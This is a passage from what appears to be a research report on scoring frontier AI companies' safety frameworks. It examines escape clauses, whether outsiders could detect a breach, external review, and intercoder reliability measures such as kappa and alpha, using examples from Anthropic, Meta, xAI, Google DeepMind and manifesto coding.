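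Meta's test is the clearest case of an escape clause inside a trigger. Under the 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified, and Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce the risk. That duty is severe, but it would not apply if Meta and another developer each had a model that could guide an amateur through building the same weapon. Neither model would uniquely enable the attack, since the attacker could use the other one, so Meta could continue. Meta could also avoid the duty by waiting, because a model that would have been unique in March may not be by June. It would not have to invoke an exception or explain itself, because on its own reading the duty never arose.

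Meta's security measures include a more ordinary escape clause. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". That condition depends on Meta's view of what it can afford, whether or not a competitor acts.

There is a reasonable case for competitor clauses. If anyone can download an unprotected model, filters on a similar model may prevent little harm, and the company that uses them loses customers and influence to the one that doesn't. A developer that expected this might refuse to promise strict safeguards without an exit. The argument is weaker when the models aren't close substitutes. A second unprotected model may be cheaper, easier to use or better at one step of an attack, and it gives attackers an alternative if the authorities shut down the first.

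The industry-wide decline that Stelling and colleagues fear could happen without any company breaking its commitment. Suppose two companies each accept up to 10 per cent more risk than the riskiest model already on the market, and take turns releasing models at that limit. After ten releases, the accepted risk is about 2.6 times the starting level (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI's condition would prevent this escalation, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival can't set a new low. The company could still lower its standard most of the way to a careless rival's. A fixed baseline, such as the world without generative AI in version 3.1 of Google's framework, is safer because rivals' releases can't change it.

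Competitor clauses also let developers loosen their safeguards during a race, when an outsider would most want those safeguards to hold. The Geneva Conventions restrict withdrawal when their rules are most needed. A state can normally withdraw on a year's notice, but Helfer notes that if it is at war when it gives notice, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until peace has come and the prisoners and other protected people have gone home. The state therefore stays bound during the war, which is the situation the rules were written for.

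### How often a strict duty with two escapes binds

Suppose a developer commits itself as follows:

> If a model crosses threshold X, we must not release it without an outside report, unless a competitor has released a comparable model or our board finds that delay would harm the public interest.

The verb and the threshold would both score well. Now imagine all the plausible occasions on which a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a competitor has a comparable model on 60 per cent of them, and the board could credibly make its finding on 50 per cent. If the two escapes are independent, the duty binds only when both are closed:

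(1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

The strict duty therefore binds 20 per cent of the time. A third independent escape, available 30 per cent of the time, would cut this to 14 per cent. A coder who graded the escapes one at a time could easily miss their joint effect, because each looks modest by itself.

Real escapes are rarely independent. Suppose half the occasions fall in calm periods and half during a race between developers, with these chances that each escape is open:

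| Period | Competitor escape open | Public interest escape open | Duty binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 30% | 20% | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
| Race | 90% | 80% | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |
| Average | 60% | 50% | 29% |

Each escape is open as often as before, and the duty binds more often overall, at 29 per cent, but almost entirely in calm periods. An average can therefore hide the most important fact about a commitment, which is whether it binds when the company has a strong motive to break it.

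These probabilities are invented, and no coder could get them from a document. Coders can instead agree in advance on a list of situations, such as a rival releasing an unprotected model, a safeguard costing three times its budget, or a test giving an unclear result. For each one, they can mark whether the text would still require the act. The share of situations in which the duty holds depends heavily on the list, so a researcher should publish the list with the result.

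The calculation also treats a company as completely free whenever it can use an escape clause. This isn't always right, since using Anthropic's clause brings other duties. A coder could give partial credit in such cases, but only for duties the company didn't already have.

### The strongest sentence or the easiest exit

Anyone giving each commitment a single grade has to base it on either "must not release" or the clause that lets the company release anyway. One reason to grade the main sentence is that a public promise can shape what staff, customers and officials expect, and few of them will know about the exceptions. Helfer's figures also seem to favour the main sentence, since most treaties keep all their members for decades despite having exits, but they are weak evidence that companies will leave their own exits unused. A state that withdraws from a treaty usually has to give notice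 and faces other governments that may respond, and most of the exits in frameworks have neither check.

Rosendorff and Milner's examples from trade suggest grading a commitment by its easiest exit. World trade rules have long offered several ways to protect an industry from imports, some easier to use than others. The formal escape clause requires compensation, while a complaint about unfair pricing doesn't, and economists have called such complaints a poor man's escape clause. A party that wants to get out will use the easiest exit available, so strict limits on one exit achieve little if another is left open. Grading by the easiest exit also gives companies better incentives. If a score rewards the strongest sentence, a company can gain by adding a bold promise and an inconspicuous exception. If the easiest exit determines the score, the company can only improve its score by closing that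 exit or making it harder to use.

Marking frameworks down for escape clauses could penalise openness. A company that states when it would lower its safeguards might score worse than one that states nothing and rewrites its framework when the time comes, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Coders can avoid this by treating amendment as an exit that every framework has, and counting an escape clause against a company only if the clause is easier to use than the amendment procedure. For example, if management can change the text overnight without giving reasons, that is already the easiest exit, and a clause that allows weaker safeguards in response to competitors but requires a public announcement doesn't lower the score further. Under this rule, a developer that wants a better score first has to limit its own power to rewrite the framework.

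## Scoring whether outsiders could detect a breach

A company could write a commitment with a firm verb, an exact threshold and no escape clauses, then break it without anyone outside noticing. Such a commitment is strong in every respect except verifiability. Verifiability depends partly on the wording, because a drafter can choose to promise things that outsiders can see.

Verifiability also determines how much reassurance outsiders can take from hearing of no breach. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has broken a promise, and then hears of no breach for a year. The observer should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if a breach would have come to light 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if it would have come to light 10 per cent of the time.

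### How much detection is enough

Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for decades, and they gave up on perfect detection early. In 1979 Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, defended the SALT II treaty on long-range nuclear weapons before the Senate. His test was whether the United States could detect cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, in time to respond. Paul Nitze applied a similar test to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Fred Iklé had already pointed out in *After Detection—What?* (1961) that detection deters cheating only if the cheater expects somebody to act on it.

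The International Atomic Energy Agency sets targets for how large a breach its inspectors should be able to detect and how quickly. They aim to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use. If it is still in spent fuel, the target is three months, because a state would need longer to make a weapon from it.

For a safety framework, the equivalent question is whether evidence of a breach would arrive before the harm the commitment is meant to prevent. A yearly audit is good enough to check whether a company trains its staff, but it is much less useful for a promise about releases. A company that broke that promise the day after one audit could sell the model for most of a year before the next.

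Negotiators also learned to base treaty rules on what each side could see. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, but both sides could observe flight tests. SALT II therefore counted every launcher of a type tested with a multiple-warhead missile as if it held one.

### Seven questions for a coder

A coder can break verifiability into seven questions. The examples in the table are invented.

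| Question | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the promised act? | Publishing a report | Briefing senior managers |
| Does the text name who must act? | "The board's safety committee" | "The relevant team" |
| Is there a date? | Within 30 days of release | "In due course" |
| Can outsiders see the trigger? | The public release of a model | An internal test result |
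| Will the company publish the result? | The reviewer's full findings | A summary for management |
| Does an independent party have access? | An auditor who can read test records and speak publicly | Advisers who see only what the company sends them |
| Is the earlier text still available? | An archive of every version | One web page that the company overwrites |

To detect a breach unaided, an outsider has to know that the duty has arisen, that the deadline has passed, and that the company has not acted. If any one of these facts is hidden, the outsider cannot detect the breach, even if the text does well on everything else, so adding up the yes answers would be a mistake. An independent party with access can make up for several hidden facts, provided it can tell the public what it finds.

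How easily outsiders can detect a breach also depends on what the commitment covers. Anyone with an account can try to trick a released model into giving dangerous instructions, so outsiders can partly check promises about filters. They have no similar way to check how well a company guards a model against theft or how its staff use unreleased models.

### A firm, precise promise with a hidden trigger

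In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised that if it could not yet protect a model with the required stricter security, it would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, and would pause training if one reached that level. The promise would score well on obligation because it uses the verb "will", and on precision because a footnote defines the level as at least the same effective compute.

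No outsider could tell whether Anthropic had kept the commitment, because outsiders do not know which training runs are under way, how much effective compute each has used, or whether the security work is finished. They also cannot see the earlier steps, in which staff write a report on the model's capabilities and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of these reports when it deployed a model, but for a model that it kept in-house, it expected to share details with the US government instead.

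Anthropic has broken some precise promises, and the public knows because the company disclosed it. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well it had followed the first version of the policy. It missed a three-month deadline for one round of evaluations by three days. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and those in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months.

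Anthropic deserves credit for reporting lapses this small. But outsiders cannot tell whether the list was complete, so a coder should still mark these commitments as unverifiable. Otherwise a company could improve its verifiability score by disclosing a trivial lapse.

The same policy could have tied more duties to visible events, as SALT II did. Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, commits the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The calendar triggers that duty, so anyone can see a breach if seven months pass without a report.

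### The missing model card for Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues give this as an example of a company not following through on its framework, in which xAI had undertaken to share evaluation results. Nobody needed an auditor or a leaked email to notice. The promised act was publication, so its absence was public too. If xAI had promised only to run the evaluations, outsiders could not have told whether it had skipped them or had run them and kept the results private.

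xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August. This makes the date important. A company that owes its results on the day of release breaks its word that day, while a company that owes them at no particular time can always say that they are on the way.

Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI's February draft covered Grok 4. The draft, still in force in July, excluded models already in development, and outsiders do not know when xAI began work on Grok 4. xAI could therefore argue that the draft never applied to the model.

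Grok 4 also shows why the earlier text has to stay available. Stelling and colleagues note that the model's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, so someone with only the final version could not tell that the model had exceeded them.

Old versions can be hard to find. Zhu took fourteen of the study's files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three versions known to exist. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most revisions of its main policy. Its separate compliance framework has a changelog describing four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. Withdrawing old texts also makes it harder to spot changes that a company never announced.

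### Three clauses on outside review

Promises of outside review are meant to reveal facts that outsiders can't see, but they differ greatly in how much they would reveal. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to commissioning a third-party review about once a year of whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Version 3.4 has the same clause and also has a newer one on outside review of Risk Reports.

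G42 launched its framework on 6 February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*). In its announcement, G42 promised internal governance audits and "annual external reviews to ensure compliance". The G42 summary page also lists a commitment to annual transparency reports.

| Question | Anthropic: procedural review | Anthropic: review of Risk Reports | G42: annual external review |
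|---|---|---|---|
| Act visible? | Only if someone announces it | Yes, a public written review | Only if someone announces it |
| Actor named? | Reviewer unnamed | Reviewer unnamed, but must meet published criteria | Reviewer unnamed |
| Date? | "Approximately" yearly | About 30 days after the reviewer gets the report | Yearly |
| Trigger visible? | Yes, the calendar | No, internal judgements | Yes, the calendar |
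| Result published? | Not promised | Yes, Anthropic will ask the reviewer to publish | A transparency report, not necessarily the findings |
| Independent access? | To evidence on procedure | To a nearly complete Risk Report | Not specified |
| Earlier text available? | Yes | Yes | Only one version so far |

A procedural reviewer could discover that Anthropic had skipped a capability report, or that executives had approved a release before showing the report to the board, but could not object that the report was wrong. Version 2.2 of the policy required a "compelling case" that a model was safe enough, and the two executives decided whether the case was compelling, so a weak case that went through every step would pass the review. The reviewer's reading of the procedure might not be final either, because Anthropic would follow the judgement of one of the same two executives where the policy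 was unintentionally ambiguous.

The narrow scope has advantages. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a document exists but may well disagree on whether its argument is sound. A procedural review is also cheaper, and more firms could do it. But it verifies the commitments that matter least to anyone worried about a dangerous release.

G42's wording is broader, since "compliance" could include whether its safeguards work. It is also less definite, because neither the announcement nor the summary specifies who will choose the reviewer or what the reviewer may see. A reader can check each year whether a transparency report has appeared, but a report that omitted the reviewer's criticisms would still meet the commitment as written.

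The review of Risk Reports is the strongest of the three once it begins. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers zero on whether they promised not to interfere with outside findings, but they assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which lacked this clause.

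Its weakness is that review is mandatory only when Anthropic has significantly redacted a report that covers a "highly capable" model. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the policy's third version, calls this a very high bar, and Anthropic decides whether a model has cleared it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. The Trust's power to request a review doesn't depend on management's view of the model, but the public may not know when the Trust has chosen not to use it.

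### From named councils to an "appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind's revisions to its safety framework show how much it matters whether a commitment names who must act. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) listed three internal councils as examples of the bodies that would approve the company's response to a dangerous model. One was the AGI Safety Council, which Google DeepMind (2025) described that April as a group led by its co-founder Shane Legg that analyses risks from highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. Another was the Responsibility and Safety Council, a review group.

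Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped its governance section. Version 3.1 has one again, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes, lists it among the additions. But many decisions now belong to an "appropriate governance function". A coder who checked only for a governance section would record a recovery and miss this change.

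A journalist could ask Legg whether his council had approved a model, a court could ask for its minutes, and a former member could reveal that it had never met. Outsiders would struggle to make these checks on an unnamed function, because they would not know who its members were or what minutes it kept. Google can also decide afterwards which function was appropriate, so almost any internal approval would satisfy the text. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that nobody suitable had approved the model.

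Ordinary outsiders lose less than the change of wording suggests, because Google DeepMind did not promise to publish the councils' decisions and version 2.0 was already vague about some approvals. For example, it allowed public release of a dangerous model only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" accepted the safety case. The new wording mostly hurts people who already have some access, such as employees, investigators and courts, because they no longer know whose approval to look for.

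### Auditors, staff and regulators

Delegation, the third of Abbott and colleagues' scales, covers the authority that outsiders have over a commitment. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) divide the authority that states give to international bodies into eight types. An auditor of an AI company would usually have only two of them, monitoring and advice, and could not settle disputes or change the rules. They add that the extent of a delegation depends on the body's independence and the legal effect of its decisions. By both tests, a reviewer whom the company picks, pays and can ignore has very little delegated authority.

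Delegation can also make a commitment verifiable to one audience but not another, so a coder should record who could detect a breach. For example, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a team that checks the company's risk controls and reports directly to the board. Such a team could catch breaches that no outsider would see, but the public would learn of them only if the board published the findings. The external auditors in September's White House pact have the same limitation. Internal audit was rare in the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Seven scored zero for it, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50 per cent.

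Staff are also in a position to notice a breach. Anthropic now promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, to let staff report suspected breaches anonymously, and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. These promises do not let outsiders check anything directly, but they raise the chance that outsiders would learn of a serious breach, as happened when emails about OpenAI's security reached *The New York Times*.

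Regulators have some powers that outside readers lack. Zhu notes that companies signing the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office each update to their framework within five business days, so the office can compare versions even if a company removes the old one from its website. Iklé thought detection needed a response, and California can respond with fines. But the state must first find out about the breach, which is difficult when a framework is full of hidden triggers.

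### Access in place of firm wording

A right of access can do some of the work of a firm promise. Consider two invented commitments:

> We must not release a model until its safeguards are adequate.

> We will apply the safeguards we consider suitable. An outside auditor with full access to our records will publish which safeguards we applied and whether it agrees that they were suitable.

The first commitment is worded more strictly, but outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept it. The second lets the company choose weak safeguards without breaking its word. Yet customers, officials and rivals would soon know about them, and a company that expects this may choose better ones. Stelling and colleagues accept the same reasoning. They score discretionary language lower but give credit for third-party auditing under some criteria, because auditors can verify what a company does even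 if it has promised little.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* applies the argument to Anthropic's 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced some specific safeguards with broader standards. The critique accepts this change as reasonable, since exact measures are hard to settle in advance, but argues that it makes procedural checks very important. Anthropic's procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The critique suggests strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious alternative.

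Auditors have more power when a commitment is worded more loosely. Bradley and Kelley observe that precision makes an arrangement more law-like but can be a sign that little authority has been delegated. An auditor checking a limit of 50 per cent on a named test only has to read a number, while one checking for "adequate" safeguards has to decide what adequate means. But if the company can replace an auditor it finds too strict, it still controls the standard.

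Giving auditors access should not raise a commitment's score for obligation, because it doesn't restrict what the company may do. A coder should record a loose promise with a strong auditor as weak on obligation and strong on verifiability. The access clause also needs firm wording, because "We may invite auditors where appropriate" leaves access to the company's discretion.

### Existing scoring schemes

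No published scheme scores how verifiable each commitment in a safety framework is, though several come close. Stelling and colleagues score whether a framework provides for third-party checks and published results, but not whether an outsider could detect a breach of a particular commitment. Zhu sorts commitments by subject, with categories for outside involvement and disclosure, but does not grade them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria, including transparency and external scrutiny, but does not apply them.

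*Frontier AI auditing*, a report on third-party checks of developers' safety claims, proposes AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's findings deserve given what the auditor could see. The levels would help a coder answer the question about independent access, but they rate the audit, not the commitment.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recommend that a commitment state what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did. These steps matter because, in their scoring of the 2023 White House pledges, a company that kept a promise privately gets the same zero as one that ignored it.

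A verifiability score would be unusually hard to validate, because testing whether outsiders caught a larger share of the breaches of high-scoring commitments requires knowing how many breaches nobody caught. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing a company. They would write its safety framework and a year of internal records, plant breaches in the records, and give volunteers only what the company would have made public. If the volunteers found most of the breaches of high-scoring commitments and few of the others, the score would be measuring how well outsiders can detect a breach.

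## How far coders agree

To test a codebook's reliability, researchers have coders label the same passages separately and compare the labels. The comparison should account for chance agreement, because coders who guessed would also agree some of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two coders label 100 sentences as "binding" or "not binding", with these results:

| | B: binding | B: not binding | Total |
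|---|---|---|---|
| A: binding | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: not binding | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 sentences. But each coder calls 80 per cent of the sentences binding, and two people who handed out labels at random at that rate would both say "binding" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "not binding" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone would give 68 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the coders got beyond that:

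kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The low figure is fair because the two coders agreed on only 10 of the 30 sentences that at least one of them called non-binding. Each coder's non-binding sentences included only half of the other's.

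Krippendorff's alpha, the other common coefficient, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 0.20. The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn from the pool of 200 (160 "binding" and 40 "not binding") would differ, which is 2 × (160/200) × (40/199), or about 0.32. Alpha is therefore also about 0.38.

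Alpha can handle any number of coders, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. The last feature matters for a ladder of verbs, because two coders who read a promise as "must" and "will" barely disagree, while two who read it as "must" and "may" disagree seriously. Plain kappa treats both disagreements alike. A version of alpha for ordered categories counts the second as more serious, and it suits the ladder because it uses only the order of the rungs.

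Neither coefficient shows whether disagreement runs in one direction. If coder A had called all 20 disputed sentences binding and coder B had called none of them binding, alpha would stay at 0.38 and kappa would rise to 0.41. One-sided disagreement is easier to fix, because it often comes from a single unsettled rule, such as whether the present tense counts as a promise. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) proposes measuring systematic and random disagreement separately, alongside alpha, partly so that researchers can write better instructions.

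### How much agreement is enough

The usual labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, is stricter, asking for 0.8 and allowing only tentative conclusions down to 0.667. No theorem supports any of these numbers, and a sensible threshold would depend on the use, since a newspaper ranking can tolerate more error than a decision to impose a fine.

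A fixed threshold is also harder to meet on some texts than on others, because the coefficients fall when one label dominates. If the two coders had agreed on 40 binding and 40 non-binding sentences and disagreed on the other 20, with each coder calling 10 of those binding, their raw agreement would still be 80 per cent, but kappa would be 0.60. Equally careful coders will therefore tend to get a lower kappa on a framework made up almost entirely of firm promises. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), two coders agreed on 28 of 30 items but got a kappa of only 0.474, because nearly every item had the same label. In such cases, the researchers accepted raw agreement of 90 per cent instead.

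*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent, also reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa to account for rare labels. With two labels, this is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the 100 sentences would score 0.60. That looks better, but it hides the coders' failure to agree on which promises were loose, and those may be the ones that matter in a study of bindingness. Researchers can avoid arguing over which coefficient to use by publishing the table of counts, from which readers can calculate any of them.

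Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object that researchers typically improve their coding until it reaches an arbitrary reliability threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them in the analysis. They show that this can severely bias estimates.

A calculation shows one way that could happen with frameworks. Suppose coders mislabel one in ten firm sentences as loose and one in ten loose sentences as firm. A company whose promises are 90 per cent firm would come out at 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a company at 30 per cent would come out at 34. The real gap of 60 points would shrink to 48. Random mistakes make firm companies look looser and loose companies look firmer, so they don't simply cancel out.

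### What happened with party manifestos

Political scientists have run this kind of test on a much larger project, the Manifesto Project, which has coded nearly 4,000 election manifestos from more than 50 countries. *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single expert assigns every sentence of a manifesto to one of 56 categories, such as "Labour Groups: Positive". Researchers then use the category totals to place each party on a left-right scale.

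In *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2011) had trained coders code sample manifestos supplied by the Comparative Manifesto Project, then compared the results with the project's own master codings. They concluded that misclassification was a serious and systemic problem and that the project should significantly simplify its coding scheme.

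*Day 3*, a set of lecture slides (Benoit 2011), reports tests of seventeen coders against the master version of one text and twelve against that of another. In one comparison, the master coding gave a left-right score of 25.2 on a scale from −100 to 100, while the median test coder's score was 5.96. The published data would place the party clearly on the right, but the median test score put it close to the centre. This is the same shrinkage as in the calculation above, and it would have affected any comparison of parties based on the scores.

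The coders in that experiment received texts already divided into units. When coders had to divide the texts themselves, their totals for one text had a standard deviation of 19 units. A coefficient calculated on ready-made units leaves out this disagreement, so it overstates the reliability of the whole method. The same caution applies to safety frameworks, where splitting a sentence at "and" can change the share of firm promises.

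McDonald and Budge defend the manifesto data in *Getting it (approximately) right (and center and left!)*, arguing that one of the two earlier assessments of random error overstated its reliability, the other understated it, and the estimates have held up across many applications. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Mikhaylov and his co-authors looked at mistakes in individual categories, while McDonald and Budge estimate the reliability of the data overall. A score built from hundreds of sentences can be more reliable than any one label, provided the mistakes aren't all in the same direction.

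Benoit and colleagues tried a simpler scheme with more readers. Their coders decided only whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, then placed it on a five-point scale. Online workers with no expertise coded 18,263 sentences from British manifestos this way, and their averaged results were indistinguishable from those of experts. Benoit and colleagues attribute much of the original scheme's unreliability to the number of categories and the unclear boundaries between them. For frameworks, this favours asking several people a few plain questions over asking one expert to use a finely graded scale. One such question is whether the company could skip an act without breaking its word.

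There is less evidence on coder agreement in summit research. The Global Governance Program's manual calls its split between high-binding and low-binding verbs "fast and reliable" but gives no agreement figure. Raw agreement would be a poor test of reliability because coders can often agree by chance. The manual grades 93 per cent of commitments from the 1975 summit as high binding, and two coders who assigned that label at random at the same rate would agree 87 per cent of the time. For the 1996 summit, where the share is 51 per cent, they would agree half the time. Coders who agreed on 90 per cent of commitments would therefore have a kappa of about 0.23 for 1975 and 0.80 for 1996.

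### What the scorers of AI frameworks report

Stelling and colleagues had two researchers assign the first scores and two others review them until disagreements were minimal. Their description of the method includes no agreement coefficient. One would be hard to calculate, because the reviewers checked existing scores instead of scoring the frameworks without seeing the first scores.

There is a reasonable argument for working this way. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) also settled disagreements by discussion, and deliberately reported no kappa between its two human coders. It argues that kappa would reflect how ambiguous a definition was when it was measured, rather than the quality of the definition the team finally agreed on. But the study then tested whether the finished codebook worked for a coder that had no part in writing it, a language model. Agreement within SaferAI doesn't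 show whether another team using the same 65 criteria would reach the same scores.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) is not always sharp. If a second team gave one company 25 per cent instead of 10 on a fifth of the criteria, and all criteria carried equal weight, the company's total would rise by three points. Six of the twelve companies have totals between 16 and 21 per cent, so this rise could move a company past several others. Anthropic and OpenAI, at 34 and 33 per cent, would still be far ahead of the rest.

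Discussion also cannot remove a bias that all the coders share. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which finished third with 24 per cent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and nothing suggests that it raised the score, but only an outside coder could check. Because they published their quotations and reasoning, someone could do this with little effort by hiding the scores and asking new coders to supply their own.

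Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute could do the same with its index. The institute averages its experts' grades, keeps the individual grades confidential, and reports no agreement coefficient in its description of the grading. A C for safety frameworks might mean every reviewer gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without names. A wide spread wouldn't necessarily mean the reviewers had read the evidence differently, since each could decide which indicators mattered most.

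In the safety frameworks part of its index, the institute uses SaferAI's set of indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. The index and SaferAI's ratings are therefore not fully independent, and some agreement between them is to be expected.

Coggins and colleagues' affordance analysis of OpenAI's framework has a more basic problem. Without a rule for what counts as a feature, two analysts might code different items, and they would then have no shared items from which to calculate an agreement coefficient.

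### Zhu's three checks

Zhu's study reports far more reliability evidence than any other study of safety frameworks. A Claude language model assisted with the first coding of the 710 commitments, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually. Each commitment received three codes, which record whether it had changed materially, the outcome (mainly the direction of the change), and whether the developer's own account announced, partly announced or omitted the change.

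In the first check, the same model coded every commitment three more times without seeing the earlier codes. The runs agreed closely with one another but often disagreed with Zhu on the announcement question (alpha of 0.69 to 0.71 across all commitments). Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any run had differed from the existing codes. New instances of the model then coded those 249 blind, and Zhu reconsidered the 92 that were still in dispute. In the final check, two different Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded a sample of 50 commitments.

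In the table, the announcement column covers only commitments for which the choice between the three announcement codes arose.

| Comparison (alpha) | Material or not | Outcome | Announced or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs, with one another | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Repeat runs, with Zhu's final codes | 0.94–0.95 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.70–0.71 |
| Blind recoding of the 249 disputed commitments, with Zhu's re-examined codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
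| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with Zhu's codes | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The 0.43 is less worrying than it looks. The coders agreed on 93 per cent of those cases, but nearly all of the cases were material changes, so chance agreement was high, which lowered the figure. These were also the hardest cases in the study.

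The agreement figures for Zhu's final codes are somewhat suspect because Zhu changed many codes, including 125 announcement codes, after seeing where the model disagreed. That procedure accounts for part of the closer agreement. Zhu also published the results under the earlier codes, which allows a comparison. The share of material changes that a reader could not clearly identify from the developer's account fell only from 67 to 64 per cent with the final codes. But the share that the account left out altogether fell from 53 to 30 per cent, because 84 codes changed from "silent" to "partly announced". Findings that depend on the distinction between those two codes are therefore much weaker than findings that don't.

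Opus and Sonnet disagreed with Zhu mostly over the line between "announced" and "partly announced". Their alphas of 0.59 and 0.60 are below Krippendorff's minimum for even tentative conclusions, and the margins of error are wide (0.30 to 0.82 for one of them) because the sample has only 33 relevant commitments. The main conclusion about direction held, since all three coders classed most changes to existing commitments in the sample as weakenings, removals or relocations (85 per cent for Zhu, 78 and 77 per cent for the two models).

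### When the coders are the same model

Zhu calls the lack of any independent human coder the study's most consequential limitation. Every coder in the three checks was a Claude model working from a codebook Zhu wrote, and Zhu, who had a hypothesis to test, settled every dispute.

Benoit's slides rank three kinds of reliability test. The weakest is stability, in which the same coder repeats the work. Reproducibility, in which different people work separately from the same instructions, is stronger, and accuracy, a comparison with a trusted standard, is the strongest. Three runs of one model are close to a test of stability. They show that the answers don't vary much from run to run, but the runs share the same training and so probably the same misreadings.

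Suppose three coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree 68 per cent of the time, and the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, but the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time. Agreement alone therefore doesn't show how accurate the coders are.

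On Zhu's announcement question, Opus and Sonnet agreed with each other at 0.79 but with Zhu at only about 0.6. The models seem to share a reading of the codebook that Zhu, who wrote it, does not, and the coefficients don't show which reading is better. Comparing two models from different companies would be a somewhat stronger test, though they may have learned from much of the same text.

Human coders can also share mistakes, particularly if one person trained them all. But a contract lawyer, an engineer and a journalist are likely to misread a framework in different ways, so their agreement would be better evidence that they had read it correctly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of people who campaigned to keep an AI model available, describes plans for separate tests of agreement among models, among people, and between the two. Researchers who code frameworks could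 run similar tests, and Zhu has released the 50-commitment sample and its instructions so that people can code it.

Those people would still be working from Zhu's list of commitments, as the models were, so the test wouldn't show whether they would have picked out the same commitments from the document. It would also test agreement on changes between versions, not on where a given commitment falls between "must" and "may". Researchers could test that by giving several people a few complete frameworks, having each person find and grade the commitments alone, and publishing the grades from before any discussion.

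## Scoring commitment language by computer

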